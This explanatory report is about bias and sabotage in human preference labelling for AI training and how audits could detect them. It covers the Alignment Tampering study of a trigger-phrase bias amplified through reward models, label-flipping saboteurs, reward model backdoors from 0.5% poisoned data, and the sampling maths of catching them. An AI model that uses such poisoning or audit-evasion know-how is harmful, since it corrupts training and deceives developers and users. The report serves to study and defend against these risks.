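Unbiased labelers can still push a model in one direction if the better answers they see also have a political lean. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studied this possibility. Developers usually ask labelers to compare answers from the model being trained. If its biased answers are also its best ones, honest labelers will choose them for their quality, and the reward model will learn to reward the bias too.

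To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that didn't when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". GPT-4.1 stood in for the labelers and ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting preference pairs, only the chosen answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Survey participants showed the same pattern, at 36% and 1.3%.

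After training on these preferences, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%, with both RLHF and DPO. But when the researchers showed GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher 77% of the time. The bias arose after the labeling, when the reward model learned from the rankings, so investigating the labelers would not have revealed it.

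The researchers found similar results for nine other biases, including sexism, populism and promotion of Tesla, when they generated up to 16 answers and kept the one with the highest reward. The effect also appeared when the biased answers were only slightly better, but disappeared when they were no better. In another test, it appeared once 5% of the pairs in an otherwise ordinary preference dataset favored a biased answer over an unbiased one.

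Replacing the labels didn't solve the problem. Four outside reward models that penalized the word "AI" still picked the answers containing it, because those answers were better. Retraining the reward model on new preferences eventually suppressed the bias, but the answers also improved less. Hahm and colleagues devised a detector that looks for two clusters of answers with different rewards, but it wrongly flagged 56% of clean cases.

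The researchers deliberately trained the model in these experiments to link quality with bias, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such a link. A weaker link seems plausible. If a model has read more good writing on one side of an issue, it may argue that side more clearly. Honest labelers could then choose the left-leaning answer 55% of the time because it is better written, and training would reward its political slant as well as its clarity.

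### Which outside information helps?

Randomly assigning items to labelers is the cheapest remedy, but it solves only part of the problem. If one labeler receives many pairs in which the left-leaning answer is better, a 55% share doesn't show that the labeler is biased. Comparisons between hospitals have the same problem when some treat sicker patients. Random assignment evens out such differences, so the client can estimate $d_i$ fairly, but it doesn't help the client estimate $b$, the lean that all labelers share.

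An independent sample of people can show that the pool of labelers is unusual. The client already knows the pool's share almost exactly, so about 784 labels from the sample would be enough to detect a 5-point gap. But if the sample works without the client's guidelines, the gap could come from the instructions instead of the labelers. The public can also share the pool's bias, in which case the comparison would not reveal it. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether an AI judge can replace human labelers, acknowledges that a bias shared by the people and the AI limits every test based on human labels.

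A trusted reference set can correct even a bias that all labelers share. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) simulated panels of 20 AI judges that all measured the wrong thing to the same degree, and used 100 or 400 human labels to correct them. This worked even when the judges' preferences were opposite to the humans', because reliably wrong judgments are still informative. It worked less well when the judges were near-copies of each other and measured something largely unrelated to what the humans valued. On political questions, though, any slant in the reference set becomes part of the standard used to correct the other labels. The same is true of the trusted pairs used for influence scores.

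Mirrored pairs need less agreement about the right answer. One pair sets a strong argument for rent control against a weak argument opposing it. Its mirror sets an equally strong argument against rent control beside an equally weak one in favour. If supporting rent control counts as the left-leaning position, quality helps the left in the first pair and hurts it by the same amount in the second:

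$$P_1(\text{left})=\sigma(q+b),\qquad P_2(\text{left})=\sigma(-q+b)$$

We now have two equations for the two unknowns. Suppose the pool chooses the left-leaning answer on 74% of the first kind of pair and 34.4% of the second. The log-odds are 1.05 and −0.65. Half their sum gives $b=0.20$, and half their difference gives $q=0.85$. The labelers choose the stronger argument 74% of the time when it is left-leaning and 66% of the time when it is right-leaning, whereas a neutral pool would choose it 70% of the time either way.

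Detecting this lean at 5% significance and 80% power takes about 940 labels, half on each kind of pair. Fewer than a tenth of the 10,000 labelers could supply them by judging one pair each, although the three million ordinary labels could not reveal the lean at all. Finding one slanted person remains expensive because, with the Bonferroni correction, each labeler would have to judge about 3,500 mirrored pairs. At 50 cents a pair, testing the whole workforce would cost the client 17.5 million dollars.

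Psychologists have long used this design on people. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty judged studies with identical methods and opposite results, and both groups rated a study's quality higher when it supported their view. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 such experiments with more than 18,000 participants in total. On average, how well the material suited people's politics had a correlation of 0.245 with how favourably they judged it. The correlations for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) did not differ detectably. A politically balanced pool of labelers may therefore be close to neutral overall, though it could still lean one way on particular topics.

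These experiments also show a problem with mirrored pairs. Someone with good reason to expect a certain result may doubt a study that contradicts it, and this justified doubt looks the same as bias. Ditto and colleagues reduced this problem by including only closely matched material and by requiring judgments of the material itself, not just of the general issue. An honest writer also can't produce two equally strong arguments where the evidence clearly favours one side, as on some questions about climate change.

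Developers already use mirrored requests to test finished models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time, less often than AI graders did. Anthropic also notes that political bias has no agreed definition. *Clash of Languages* (2026) uses Anthropic's criteria to measure whether a model hedges or refuses more often when a request opposes a position than when it supports it.

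Someone still has to choose the texts that represent the two sides. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) has a judge place each answer on a five-point scale between a left-wing text and a right-wing one. If the left-wing text is mild and the right-wing one extreme, the scale's midpoint is right of centre, and a neutral answer will look left-leaning.

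## What would an audit of the whole labelling process have to include?

If a pool of labelers chooses the left-leaning answer 55% of the time, an auditor can't tell from the labels alone whether the labelers, the guidelines or the answers caused the lean. The auditor has a better chance of finding out if they can also see how the client and the vendor produced the labels.

### Which records would an auditor need?

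| Record | What an auditor could find with it |
|---|---|
| Every dated version of the guidelines, and the answers to labelers' questions | A slant that the client or a manager ordered |
| A code for the labeler and the reviewer behind each label | A slant that comes from a few people |
| Which items each person received, and how the vendor assigned them | Sensitive subjects steered to particular labelers |
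| The original label and every correction, with times | A reviewer who overrules honest disagreement |
| Rejected labels, batches and people, with reasons | Pressure to conform, and spam that reached the client |
| Pay rates, time limits and payments | Reasons to hurry, and several accounts run by one person |
| Contracts with subcontractors | Instructions added between the client and the labeler |

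An audit needs the date of each guideline change so that auditors can compare labels from before and after it. In the earlier rent control example, a new rule favouring direct answers cut the share of labels for the balanced answer from 70% to 35%. About 30 labels from before the rule and 30 from after would usually be enough to detect a drop that large. If everyone's labels change when the rule takes effect, the client probably caused it, but if only one person's labels change, that person is the more likely cause.

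Written guidelines leave out some instructions. InstructGPT's researchers answered labelers' questions in a chat room, and managers at GlobalLogic reportedly told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something. An auditor would therefore have to read the chat messages and talk to labelers.

An audit needs the labelers' original labels because reviewers can change them. Suppose labelers choose the balanced answer on rent control 700 times out of 1,000, and a reviewer reverses half of the other 300 labels. The finished dataset has 850 labels for the balanced answer, so someone who sees only that dataset will think the labelers agreed more than they did. With the original labels, an auditor can see that the reviewer made 150 of those choices.

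A correction log doesn't capture labelers who give in before anyone corrects them. To find them, an auditor could compare each person's labels from before and after their first rejection. If the share of direct answers falls from 30% to 15%, about 120 pairs from each period would usually be enough to detect the drop. The labeler may just understand the guidelines better after the rejection, so the auditor would also need the reviewer's reason for it.

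Assignment records show whether a few people supply all the labels on a subject. If a vendor sends every rent control pair to the same five of its 40 labelers, one partisan among the five supplies a fifth of the labels on rent control but only about a fortieth of the labels in the dataset. Payment records can show whether several accounts that agree with one another belong to the same person.

The audit also needs records from both sides of each handover. Scale's internal documents, for instance, weren't enough to determine whether its spam reached Google's training data. If each batch kept the same number from the vendor to the training run, an auditor could trace it through both sets of records.

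### China's labelling standard

The most detailed official rules on labelling records come from China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the draft, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). The final version, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025, GB/T 45674-2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

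Both versions divide the work among four roles: a labeler produces the label, a reviewer checks it, an arbitrator decides when labelers disagree or somebody disputes a label, and a supervisor spot-checks everyone's work. Both also treat "safety" labels, which teach a model to avoid harmful or forbidden content, more strictly than "functional" labels, which teach it to do tasks.

| | 2024 draft | Final standard |
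|---|---|---|
| Separation of roles | Nobody may hold two roles in the same task | The labeler and the reviewer must be different people |
| Correction log | Who gave the original label, who changed it, both versions and both times | The same |
| Review of safety labels | At least one reviewer must approve each label | The same |
| Rejection of a batch | If more than 5% of safety labels fail | The same |
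| Recommended share of safety labels | At least 30% of fine-tuning labels | At least 3% of labels |
| Manual checks | Reviewers check a sample | Randomly chosen labelers who did not work on the batch check a sample |
| Audit | Inspect records, question labelers and sample the data | Inspect records and data, test the platform, then pass or fail each area |

The final standard kept the core of the draft but weakened the separation of roles. A reviewer may now also act as arbitrator, so if a labeler disputes a correction, the reviewer who made it could also decide the dispute. A supervisor could likewise spot-check their own reviews.

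Only safety labels need individual approval, and in a dataset at the recommended minimum, 97% of the labels are functional. The firm organising the work must check some functional labels by hand in every batch, but SAMR sets no sample size.

The 5% rule catches poor work more reliably than sabotage. Suppose somebody flips 100 labels in a batch of 10,000 safety labels, and reviewers correct 80 of them and miss 20. The recorded failure rate is 0.8%, so the batch is valid. An auditor could use the correction log to check whether the 80 labels came from one person, but the rule doesn't require that check.

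The final version also added some protections. It lists data poisoning as a risk, which the draft did not, and it brings in checkers from outside the batch. These checkers have less reason to protect a colleague, but they may have had the same training and followed the same rules, so they could still miss a slant shared by the whole workforce.

Under the draft, auditors would have chosen labelers at random and tested them through interviews or other methods. The final procedure relies instead on documents, work records, the data and the platform. For example, an auditor performs an ordinary operation on the platform and checks that the log records it. This confirms that the log works, but not that old entries are unaltered. Without interviews, an auditor could easily miss spoken instructions.

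Neither version covers pay or subcontracting, and neither tells firms to keep old guidelines. Firms must retrain and retest labelers after a major change to the rules, so an auditor might at least be able to tell from training records when a change happened. The draft guide *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南* (2025), from the Chinese industry association CECC, builds on the national standard and is also meant for outside firms that check compliance.

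### An audit can certify a slant

The final standard takes its definition of the main safety risks from SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a companion standard for AI services that lists 31. Many, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, would be familiar to developers elsewhere. Others are political, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. According to CSET's introduction to SAMR's draft, the rules include censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unflatteringly.

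Suppose a user asks whether a Chinese government policy failed. One answer accurately criticizes the policy, and the other praises it. A labeler prefers the first, but a reviewer decides that it harms the national image and reverses the label. The correction log now shows which labeler departed from the rules. If more than 5% of the safety labels fail for reasons like this, the firm must discard the batch. An auditor who then compares the surviving labels with the guidelines will find that they comply, and better controls would only have removed more of the accurate criticism.

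A model can't satisfy these rules just by refusing to discuss politics, because the companion standard also calls for at least 500 test questions that a model should not refuse, including questions about China's system and image. Labelers therefore have to teach acceptable answers as well as refusals. It is uncertain how strictly officials will enforce the rules. CSET, introducing its translation of SAMR's companion standard, doubts that the more stringent measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

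A private company's guidelines would raise the same problem. A tutor who followed xAI's instruction to look for "woke ideology" would pass an audit that checked only whether tutors followed instructions. An auditor also has to judge the guidelines, for instance with the accuracy and swap tests described earlier.

### How many labels would an auditor have to recheck?

An auditor can't reread millions of labels, but can recheck a random sample. If a share $p$ of the labels is corrupt, the chance that $n$ random checks miss every corrupt label is

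$$(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of labels are corrupt, an auditor who checks 100 at random has a 37% chance of missing every corrupt one. The auditor needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, or about 1,000 if 0.3% are corrupt. In general, a 95% chance takes about $3/p$ checks, where $p$ is the fraction of labels that are corrupt.

At two minutes a pair, 1,000 checks take about 33 hours. That is little work for a dataset of a million labels, which would have cost the client 500,000 dollars at 50 cents each.

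An audit that finds no corrupt labels doesn't prove that the dataset is clean. If 0.5% of the labels are corrupt, a random sample of 299 labels has a 22% chance of containing none of the corrupt ones. Corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough for the reward model backdoor described earlier.

These numbers hold only if the reviewer recognises every corrupt label they check. If reviewers recognise only half of them, the auditor needs twice as many checks. On contested subjects the method can fail altogether. Suppose an auditor rechecks 299 rent control labels, and three are from a saboteur who wants the model to give direct answers. If 30% of honest labelers also prefer the direct answer, about 89 honest labels will look just like the saboteur's three.

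An auditor who suspects particular subjects can make far fewer checks. Suppose 0.3% of all labels are corrupt, and all of them concern political pairs, which make up 2% of the dataset. Then 15% of the political labels are corrupt, and 19 random checks of political pairs give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Making 19 checks on each of 20 subjects would take 380 checks. But this works only if the saboteur concentrated on one of those subjects and the reviewer can recognise a corrupt label.

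SAMR's companion standard covers all training data, not just labels, and uses a larger sample with a lenient pass mark. For each type of data, such as text or images, assessors check at least 4,000 random items by hand, and the data pass if at least 96% are acceptable. If 0.3% of the items were corrupt, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 12 of them, but the data could pass with up to 160 unacceptable items in that sample.

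The test measures overall quality well, since data with 3% bad items would almost always pass and data with 5% would almost always fail. To find sabotage, an auditor would also have to investigate where the bad items came from.

### What do developers disclose about their labelers?

Outsiders can rarely begin such an audit, because most large developers publish little about their labelers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no measures of disclosure. Three of the measures concern labelers: where the company gets new human-made data, what instructions it gives the people who make it, and those people's pay, location and protections. Another measure is whether the company names an outside party with direct access to its training data.

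The published scores combine the three labeler measures with nine others on how companies acquire data. IBM earned all 12 points, AI21 Labs 11 and Writer seven. Google and Meta earned four each, Anthropic three and OpenAI one. xAI, Mistral and Midjourney earned none, so they got no credit for the labeler measures. For most of the other companies, the combined score doesn't show which points they earned.

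Outside access is even rarer. Eight companies earned no points on the measures of data properties, which include outside access. Three more earned only one point, for disclosing how much data they used. Only IBM and possibly Writer could have received credit for outside access.

A developer could earn a perfect score without disclosing everything an auditor needs. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, one of the index's company reports, includes the scoring rules. If a vendor manages the labelers, the developer need only disclose what it told the vendor, so anything the vendor added can stay hidden. The developer can also earn the point on labelers' pay, location and protections by stating that it doesn't know them. A developer that doesn't know who its labelers are can't check whether they represent the people whose views it wants.

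xAI scored zero on all four measures. Reporters had published some of its instructions to tutors months before the index came out, but the index credits companies for what they disclose themselves.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) had already found that most developers were opaque about data access and data labour. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but 55 of the 100 measures were new and others had become stricter, so the fall doesn't mean that companies withdrew that much information.

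The drop in cooperation is easier to interpret. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The index's scores cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so they don't reflect the training summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026.

### How much should outsiders see?

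Labelers have a strong claim to privacy. Their choices between responses on political topics can reveal their politics, and an employer could use a detailed log to punish dissent. Vendors can replace each name with a code that stays the same throughout a project, so that an auditor can study one person's labels without knowing who they are. In a pool of 40 labelers, however, location and working hours might be enough to identify someone. The vendor could withhold those details and report only whether two codes share a payment account, but the auditor would then have to trust that report. Prompts from real users also need protection because they may contain private conversations.

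Developers also have good reasons not to publish everything. Competitors could copy detailed guidelines, and gold questions stop working once labelers know the answers. But these are weaker reasons to refuse an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Wan and colleagues accept that copyright lawsuits and competition encourage secrecy, but argue that this can't explain the large differences between companies. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

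Disclosure may be unusually easy for IBM. It sells mainly to businesses, which may value this information more than consumers do, and it estimated the cost of its model at only 10 million dollars. A company that has spent far more on a leading chatbot has more to lose if a rival learns its training methods. Still, knowing which country labelers live in would not help a rival much.

Storing the records costs little, since three million labels with a kilobyte of history each would take up about three gigabytes. Most of the money goes on skilled people's time, especially when several vendors keep records in different forms. The index, which relies on company reports and public documents, took its team a year, and one company declined to take part because its staff were too busy. A full audit of every project would be hard to justify, so it makes sense to start with labels on politics and safety,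 where a small slant can do the most harm.

An audit is less credible when the developer selects and pays the auditor, because the auditor then has a reason to be lenient. The index counts outside access only when the outsider is financially independent of the developer. Independent auditors would need funding from somewhere else, such as a regulator or a group of large customers.

Some of the most useful information does not require an auditor. xAI already publishes the system prompts that steer Grok's answers, and it could also publish the political parts of its guidelines for tutors without revealing anything about the people who follow them.
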